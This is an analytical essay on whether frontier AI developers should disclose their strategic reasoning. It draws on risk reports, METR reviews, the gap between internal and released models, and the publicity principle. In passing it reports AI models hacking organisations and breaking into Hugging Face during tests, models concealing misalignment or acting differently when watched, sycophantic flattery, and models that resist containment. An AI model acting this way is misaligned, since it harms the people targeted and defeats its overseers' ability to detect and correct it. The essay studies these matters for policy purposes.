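# Transparency about the strategic reasoning of the small groups that steer advanced AI, and the case for secrecy

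## What strategic reasoning is, and who can see it

A few companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A few dozen people in these companies and in the governments that deal with them decide what to build, when and how fast, what to release, which safeguards to use, which risks to accept and what to tell others. Their strategic reasoning consists of the premises, forecasts and trade-offs behind these decisions. Outsiders usually see only the outcome, such as whether a model is released.

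The innermost circle is the chief executive, the senior researchers and the board. Safety and security teams work close to them, testing models and advising on whether they are fit for use. Some government officials are also close to this circle. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, officials backed the idea of stationing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Investors, who pay for the training, and various advisers can have considerable influence without holding any office. These people know different things. A safety researcher may know exactly how a model behaved in testing but not the revenue forecast that was weighed against the results, while a director may know the forecast but have read only two pages on the tests.

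People disagree about whether outsiders should be able to examine this reasoning. Those who want scrutiny argue that outsiders would catch errors, that a company owes an explanation to the people it puts at risk, and that secrecy reduces trust. The most serious of those risks is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Some philosophers add a publicity principle, under which a policy is unjust if it could not survive being openly acknowledged to the people it affects.

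Defenders of secrecy answer that people argue less frankly when they expect an audience. They also worry about information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One kind, the attention hazard, arises when drawing attention to a powerful possibility causes harm, even if the possibility is already known. Disclosure also carries competitive risk, because it may strengthen rivals or make all competitors hurry and cut back on safety.

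### Five things a developer can disclose

The word "openness" covers too much to be useful on its own. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called it "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, and judged those dimensions differently. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not lead to other kinds of openness. He generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, and had mixed views on openness about capabilities. Openness about code and science concerned him more, because it could make a race between developers tighter. For decisions about advanced AI, it helps to distinguish five things that can be disclosed: weights and code, capabilities, evidence about risk, plans and goals, and the reasons and dissent behind a decision.

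Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the code to run them has the model. But a company can release a lot of code without revealing anything about how it makes decisions. In 2017, by Bostrom's account, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences, and all four companies had released source code for AI platforms. None of them came close to the extreme he imagined, a lab where outsiders could follow management meetings through always-on webcams and microphones.

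A developer can also do the reverse, and describe what its models can do without releasing them. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports the company's internal measurements of perplexity, including figures for a model OpenAI had not released. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better.

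Evidence transparency means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion about risk, such as test results, incident records and monitoring data, so that readers can judge for themselves. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies often publish their conclusions about risk without the evidence. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

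A public conclusion can be accurate and still omit important uncertainty. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this statement with what METR disclosed about the private version of the report. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These details are consistent with the public statement, but readers could not have inferred them from it. The uncertainty mattered because METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, although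 they agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic is more forthcoming about its plans and goals. Amodei's essay sets out what he wants legislators to require of AI companies and what Anthropic will do in the meantime. But by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had not published perplexity figures comparable to OpenAI's, so readers could learn little, on this measure, about its current progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

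That leaves the reasons and the dissent, meaning which options a group rejected, which forecasts it trusted, and who objected and why. Companies sometimes give reasons. Pachocki concedes that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. He also writes that publication "took some consideration", but readers can't tell from this who argued against it or how strongly.

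Bostrom's list has no separate entry for dissent, though his imaginary webcams come closest. He also noted that better foresight and planning by society would require openness about a project's plans and capabilities, but not about its technical details. So a person can consistently want a developer to publish its reasons and keep its model weights secret. But Bostrom's finer-grained approach works only as far as a developer can be open about one thing without revealing much about another, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that evidence about the speed of research is hard to separate from information that would help a rival.

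### A specimen: the "Race to the Top"

Amodei's essay also contains a piece of strategic reasoning complete enough to take apart. It answers an obvious question about Anthropic: why would people who think AI dangerous build it? He calls the answer the "Race to the Top". By this he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He means showing that responsible practices are possible, and then using market-like pressure to induce them in the rest of the industry. Written out as premises, with a note on who could check each, the argument goes roughly like this:

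1. The danger from AI is not a fixed chance of disaster. It depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. (Outsiders can argue about this on public evidence.)
2. Stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible. It is also undesirable, because the benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build AI first. (Outsiders can weigh most of this, though officials may hold intelligence about foreign projects.)
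3. A careful company can develop safety techniques that others adopt once it publishes them. (Outsiders can check. Publications have dates, and so do the rivals' later policies and papers.)
4. Responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them. (Mostly insiders. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest almost without fail. Only the companies know what happened next.)
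5. Sharing detailed analyses of risk improves society's oversight. (Outsiders can judge the analyses they receive. They cannot judge what the company left out.)
6. A leading company pulls the others upward with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. (Outsiders can see who releases what and when. How much a rival sped up in response is in the rival's internal plans.)
7. So far the strategy has worked on balance. Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. (Insiders. The public may hear of a sacrifice, but its size depends on what the company would otherwise have earned or built.)
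8. It is possible to build AI safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. (Insiders hold much of the best evidence on the first half. The second half is a statement about their own future conduct.)

From these Amodei concludes that the overall risk from AI can be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

The argument depends on the trade-off between leading AI development and accelerating it. Amodei calls this "a real tension" and admits that Anthropic has handled it imperfectly and made many mistakes. He candidly adds in a note that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, only less powerfully. This makes his argument harder to defend. If a company in second place also has some influence, the case for being first depends on how much more influence the lead gives and how much more it speeds up development. Amodei doesn't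 quantify either when he states the argument.

Full disclosure would not settle whether the conclusion is right, since insiders cannot observe a world without Anthropic any more than the public can. But it would let outsiders check the facts behind the conclusion: what the company gave up and when, whether rivals changed course afterwards, and how fast its own research was moving. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the speed of that research because publishing it might speed up the race. As a result, outsiders who suspect that the company is itself speeding up the race cannot examine some of the most relevant facts.

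Amodei still rejects a pause, but he now thinks developers must slow down enough to steer safely. His earlier essay called for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some.

### The internal–external gap

The models themselves are the most consequential thing now out of public view. The internal–external gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between the best model a company uses itself and the best it has released. Some gap is ordinary, because testing takes time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that GPT-4, by OpenAI's own account, went through six months of safety work and refinement before its release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI seems to have used GPT-5.5 in-house before releasing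 it, and Anthropic seems to have done the same with Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The gap between unreleased models and those on sale now seems to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) cites sources who describe the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than anything on sale. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems.

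*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits lines to OpenAI's perplexity figures for its released models, which gives a rough measure of their progress. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The paper plots the internal model separately and leaves it out of the fit. That model lies beyond GPT-6.2 by what Mowshowitz calls "a further gap". At the new rate, a model six months ahead of the public is ahead by about 0.078 in log-perplexity, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate.

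These perplexity figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. On this measure GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, hardly differ, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small set of test data. The figures make it likely that the gap in capability for any given delay is widening, but they don't measure by how much in terms of what the models can do.

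The delay before release may also lengthen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that companies have incentives to hold models back. Releasing a model takes work that contributes nothing to building the next one, such as filters against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal review, and extra training on things like slide decks. New releases may also provoke the public or the government if each one threatens another group of workers. Meanwhile, a company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less to gain from selling today's model. The strength of this argument depends on how much revenue companies would give up now for a later gain. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed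 the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant thought a company would never release its large model and would instead train cheaper ones from it to sell.

Besides capabilities, outsiders also miss how models are tested and safeguarded inside the labs. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the evaluations companies publish may not match how the models actually run. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Catherina Gioino, 2026) presents his remarks alongside the companies' own admissions. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public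 versions when they hacked three companies. Both cases were tests, so they are weak evidence about everyday internal use, but they show that a company's internal models may lack safeguards that its public products have.

Internal models affect even people who never use them. Companies use their best systems to do AI research, so internal use is "upstream" of public products, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it, and shapes what the public gets and when. Closing the gap between internal and public systems would not make that research visible. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed whenever it does privileged work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They want companies to disclose, for instance, how long such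 models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should make public.

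A few outsiders do have access to AI companies' most capable internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it to METR's evaluators for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Dissent has mostly had to reach the public by other routes. Mills's report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their best models, which had proved hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, but others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

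The sources are anonymous, some may work elsewhere, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Neither company disputed the substance of their claims in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, as it had when it delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Still, the disagreement is about a premise of the Race to the Top, that AI can be built safely. Amodei has published his view under his own name, while the employees who doubt the premise spoke to a reporter anonymously.

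## Would outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a forecasting group, thinks a small team working in secret is likely to misjudge whether its own AI is safe. He argued this in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

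### A few dozen people judging their own work

Kokotajlo's argument starts from his expectation that a company that builds AGI will hide it for some months. In 2025 he guessed that companies usually announced a capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He thought leaders would lengthen the delay as the stakes rose, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals and being shut down. He has been only partly right, because companies do hold back powerful models but haven't hidden that the models exist.

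Secrecy limits how many people can check the system. Kokotajlo estimates a few dozen, mostly safety staff at the leading company. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read the safety staff's reports and decide which worries to take seriously and which remedies are too burdensome. Officials would hesitate to bring in experts, since any of them might leak. Here too, things have gone a little better than he feared, since METR received extensive non-public data for its assessment of Anthropic's research this autumn.

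The people in this small group also have reasons to want good news, partly because they approved the training methods themselves. Kokotajlo imagines them discussing a redesign that would let researchers monitor a model's high-level thoughts. They reason that it would take time and money and produce a weaker system, and that the model probably isn't thinking anything terrible anyway. They could say this without lying, because the convenient answer is also plausible.

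Kokotajlo's last premise is that an AI system, unlike most machines, may hide its faults. A capable system with the wrong goals may try to stop its developers from noticing and correcting it, and if they have already given it wide access, one such failure could be catastrophic. He compares this with SpaceX, whose engineers understand their rockets far better than anyone understands a large neural network. They still lose rockets, but then they find the fault and launch again.

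He concludes that a secret project would most likely produce a superhuman system that is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones people should want it to have, while the group in charge believes it is aligned. He gives probabilities, which he calls guesses, for several kinds of misalignment. They add up to 95%, and they include a "Type 0" and a "type 6" that aren't in his list of types. An outside reader could have quickly pointed this out, which slightly supports his argument.

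Kokotajlo wants companies to publish a safety case, keep it up to date and take public comments on it. He also wants employees to be free to criticise it publicly without prior approval, and at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use. He does not call for releasing model weights. He once opposed openness because he feared it would tighten the AI race, but he now also worries that secrecy would give a few people enormous power. Under his proposal, the same few people would still make the decisions, but he estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to examining safety cases, looking for misalignment and working on fixes.

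Kokotajlo shows no calculation for his range, which seems to rest on headcount, since ten thousand researchers are roughly 300 times as many as a group of thirty. But headcount is a poor guide to how many errors people catch. Suppose each reader of a safety case has an independent 1% chance of spotting a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of N readers spots it is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 26% for 30 readers and about 95% for 300. On these assumptions, after a tenfold increase, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, more readers could add little. But if the readers share a blind spot, their chances are not independent, and thousands of them may do little better than one. And if the flaw is visible only in evidence that the company withheld, none of them can spot it. Whether the extra readers think differently from the insiders, and what they get to see, therefore matter more than how many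 there are.

His proposal to have outsiders experiment on models faces a further difficulty. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field warns that models are becoming very aware of their situation, so developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher writes, "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." This supports Kokotajlo's premise about failures that conceal themselves, but it also means that even ten thousand outsiders experimenting on such a model might see only reassuring results. They could do more good by examining how the company concludes from such results that the model is safe.

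### Evidence that other people can read

Outsiders need evidence to catch mistakes that insiders miss. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some training to improve safety, and many people wanted third parties to verify the companies' safety claims. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that such verification was premature. She thought the claims were too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers had no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies might also have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests they reported. She thinks the field first needs much more evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who, like scientists, form hypotheses about risk and find ways to test them. She wants these investigators to try to make their evidence transparent,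 though readers would still have to trust that they weren't lying.

Cotra sees three benefits. One is that companies would learn from each other. Law and custom make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports, but these seldom contain enough detail for them to copy a safety measure and test it.

Scientists outside the companies could also take part in setting standards. They have different backgrounds and incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees from going faster. These differences bear directly on Kokotajlo's worry about motives and are the best reason to expect outsiders to make different errors from insiders.

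The remaining benefit is that readers could judge the evaluators. A company might prefer a friendly evaluator, and if the evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy one. Cotra works at METR, which is one of these evaluators, so the standard she proposes would expose METR's mistakes too.

She offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example, and says that a careful reader's interpretation of it is about as good as hers, even though METR withheld its prompts and code. Readers of the assessment of Anthropic's research speed are in a much weaker position. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. More readers would be especially useful for evidence like this, but the redactions prevent them from seeing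 it.

A little direct evidence suggests that discussing work with more people brings up new ideas. For some months while METR was preparing its Frontier Risk Report, only a small group of its staff could discuss all the material. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that once METR could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. She doesn't say what they were or whether any changed a conclusion.

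### The same conclusion for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to mid-July, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and it thinks severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. It claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of these problems, and would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment.

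On 20 October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

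This difference doesn't affect whether the models of July were dangerous, but it matters for later models because companies also rely on such arguments when they build the next one. If a model is safe because it has good goals, a more capable successor trained in the same way may well be safe too. But if it is safe because it is weak, each improvement removes some of that safety, and the safety case comes to depend on the company's forecast of how fast its models will improve.

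Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public, however careful, could not have reached that view without those examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

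In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the update anticipated.

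Anthropic's staff once found a mistake while preparing material for outsiders. In July 2026 the company disclosed three hacks by its models, which it had found by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might have taken longer to find the mistake if it had not been preparing material for METR.

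### Asking for a plan

Several years before these reviews, critics were asking AI companies for written plans. In late 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, even though MIRI disagreed with the approach. It challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Rob Bensinger, who wrote up the challenge for his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a plan. He argued that writing one forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, so that people can spot contradictions and notice later when new information undermines an assumption. He added that companies could keep the sensitive parts vague.

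Many of the replies on the Effective Altruism Forum were about the etiquette of criticism. One reader asked why MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft, and others answered that expecting critics to do so would deter criticism. Another reader would have been very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed strategy in writing, and outsiders had no way of telling whether either was true.

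Before OpenAI published its strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in early 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, shared a draft with a critic, Nate Soares, who was then the head of MIRI. Soares later published his comments next to the draft and the final text, apart from some passages that he withheld at Altman's request, so anyone can compare OpenAI's stated reasoning before and after criticism.

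The differences are mostly in wording. In the draft, Altman wrote that releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get things right. Soares replied that it wouldn't help with the problems he expected, and the final text has "minimize". Soares also had qualms about the phrase "amplifier of human will" for AGI, which became "amplifier of humanity". He argued that work on capabilities was far ahead of work on alignment, and Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Altman may have made some of these changes for other reasons. Soares thought Altman had reworded the text to accommodate more views without changing his mind on the important disagreements, and partly blamed himself for not being blunt enough.

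After publication, the blogger Scott Alexander found a larger problem. He points out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that OpenAI's case for gradual release didn't support the pace at which it was releasing systems. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, so it either had other reasons for its releases or wasn't following the one it gave.

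Alexander had to guess at the other reasons. One guess was that a careful company should race ahead now and use its lead later, when safety researchers would have more powerful models to study. He doubted this because rivals had caught up with earlier leaders within months, and because the plan relies on companies becoming careful just when their products are most lucrative. He found a real gap in the reasoning using only public information. But much of his essay is an argument against positions that OpenAI may never have held, and a fuller statement would have prevented that wasted effort.

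Later that year, a post on the forum LessWrong asked companies to say outright that they were trying to build something that might cause human extinction, and to explain which circumstances made this reasonable and what observations would make them stop. One reader suggested starting with a page of the company's risk estimates. Another feared that a company publishing such numbers would lose business to one like Meta, which dismissed the danger. Someone replied that Amodei had already put the chance of disaster at around 25% without any obvious harm to Anthropic. A later reviewer of the post thought that no company had done what it asked.

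Companies have published much more since then, though it's hard to show that these requests were the cause. Google DeepMind published a paper on its approach to safety in April 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the paper to Ford announcing that it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top includes some of the reasons that the LessWrong post asked for. But his condition for stopping is a change in Anthropic's own beliefs, which outsiders can't monitor as they could a specified test result.

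### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Kokotajlo's historical example is the worry during the Manhattan Project that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He says briefly that physicists did some calculations, argued for a bit and concluded that it was safe. The details matter because a small group was judging, in secret, a risk to everyone on Earth.

In the summer of 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the burning might spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Oppenheimer still took the matter to Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior leaders, and Teller and others continued to study it at Los Alamos.

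The burning can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it, mainly through radiation from its electrons. The physicists lacked good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so they made very pessimistic assumptions. Even under these assumptions, radiation carried energy away faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

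So the man who first raised the danger and his close colleagues were the ones who checked it, and they got it right. Outsiders probably couldn't have improved much on the arithmetic. The project had recruited many of the world's best nuclear physicists, and consulting the rest would have revealed the bomb. But outsiders might have insisted on a full written argument before the first test, and on better measurements, and asked how small a chance of destroying all life was acceptable. Compton later described a limit of about three in a million, while Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. With no public record from the time, people had to rely on conflicting memories.

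One success is weak evidence that secret groups judge such risks well, since nobody would be around to record a failure. Scientists from the same laboratory later misjudged a different nuclear reaction. They assumed that lithium-7, one form of the lithium in a hydrogen bomb, would add almost nothing to the explosion. The Castle Bravo test in March 1954 yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outsiders might not have caught this error either, because it lay in specialised nuclear data.

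Two differences suggest that outsiders have more to offer AI companies now than they had to offer the physicists of 1945. Bethe could settle much of the argument with established physics, whereas Kokotajlo expects the debates inside an AGI project to involve "fewer calculations and more speculation". And many capable AI researchers work at universities, nonprofits and rival companies.

### Context, attention and dissent

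Companies can object that outsiders lack context. A public exchange in October 2026 gives some idea of how much this matters. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct, listed nine things that he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's professed concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply from Amodei, who welcomed the scrutiny in principle. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei considered four of the items ordinary business, defended two changes to safety policies by saying Anthropic needed flexibility, and agreed that the other three could have been handled better.

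One of those three was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for the incidents in which Claude hacked other organisations. Anthropic later walked this back. Another was Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which contradicts Amodei's own note that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. So an outsider caught a mistake in the company's strategic reasoning. On the other items, readers can't easily tell whether Calvin was wrong or Amodei was making excuses, and they can't fully check the costly safety measures that Amodei listed in his defence. Mowshowitz thinks that in several of those cases other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

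Insiders can miss a problem even when they have the context. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that OpenAI's tests failed to catch a 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It suggests that outside experts might have spotted this. Ordinary users did notice within days of the release, and OpenAI withdrew the update. They needed no inside knowledge because the fault showed in the model's answers, but they could not have found a flaw in the training data or in a revenue forecast this way.

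Publishing a document also doesn't mean that anyone will read it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report alone is more than sixty pages long. Mowshowitz worked through the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and drew attention to details including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But few people have the time and knowledge to do this, and most of Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would have other work to do. AI can help with the reading. Anthropic included Claude's review of its risk assessment, although this meant asking a model to judge an argument about whether models like it are dangerous.

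Scrutiny also takes time. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, notes that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions, probably about eighty years before scientists reached something like a consensus. She values the slow process because it establishes facts that people can agree on whatever their starting assumptions. But a company that must decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait for it. This is a serious problem for outside review of individual decisions, but less so for review of the premises behind them, which last much longer. Anthropic has held to the Race to the Top for years, long enough for even slow critics to examine it.

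A company might also say that its own staff disagree enough to catch its mistakes. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose duties include finding where the company may be making mistakes about safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own researchers Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. A month later Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document he had recently written for colleagues. He thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, but remained very worried about future ones.

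Insiders know the systems far better than outsiders do, and companies would be foolish to do without them. But they stand to gain more than outsiders from faster development, and people who think nobody should build such systems are unlikely to apply to work there. Bethe could win an argument at Los Alamos with a better calculation, but a worried employee at an AI company usually has no calculation that would settle the matter. Executives can therefore hear the objection and reasonably believe they have answered it.

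Insiders sometimes ask for outside criticism. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team once asked the public what the company should be doing differently, and especially wanted ideas he hadn't heard before. He promised to read every reply but said he probably wouldn't answer any, to avoid revealing anything private. This gave his critics little chance to learn which of their objections were mistaken and make better ones.

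## Are the people affected owed the reasons?

Suppose outside critics studied everything a frontier developer knew and found no mistakes. Some people would still object to the secrecy, because they think a company owes an explanation to anyone it endangers. If a man keeps explosives in the cellar of a block of flats, his neighbours can fairly demand to know why, even if he stores them perfectly. Applied to advanced AI, the argument is roughly this:

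1. Decisions about advanced AI impose large risks on people who have not consented to them.
2. Whoever imposes such risks on people owes them reasons that they can assess.
3. People cannot assess reasons that they cannot see.
4. So the decision-makers owe these people a view of their reasons.

The leaders of several AI companies have warned for years that the risks are large. It is almost as clear that the people affected haven't consented to them. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms hasn't agreed to the risk of people losing control of AI, and billions of people have never accepted any terms.

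Drivers impose risks on strangers without asking, but they follow laws that anyone can read and vote to change, and they face the same risk from everyone else on the road. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report on catastrophic risk but doesn't limit how much of it they may impose, and a developer's shareholders stand to gain far more from taking that risk than a farmer in Peru does. It is harder to say whether someone who imposes a risk on others owes them reasons. Philosophers have argued about a similar question for more than two centuries.

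### The publicity principle

The best-known version of the principle comes from Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is "incompatible with publicity", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one whose territory cuts it in two. If the large state announced this, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

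Kant's test can show that a maxim is wrong, but not that it is right. A despot with overwhelming power can announce that he will execute rebels and lose nothing by it, so his maxim passes. Kant also didn't require anyone to publish anything, since he was imagining how a maxim would fare before an ideally rational public.

The test also seems to rule out some harmless secrets. A police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggests that a plan's inability to survive publicity should count against it only when the resistance would rest at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The small states have such grounds, unlike the mafia.

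John Rawls (1999) included a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They must assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if people had openly agreed on them. The members of a society could all follow a principle without realising that the others do too, so Rawls wanted people to judge a principle by what would happen if everyone openly acknowledged it.

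His condition covers a society's principles of justice, so it doesn't directly apply to a company's release schedule. Applying it here requires arguing that the terms on which a few people are allowed to endanger everybody else are among a society's basic rules. That argument is weak for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but much more plausible for a system that its own makers think could escape human control.

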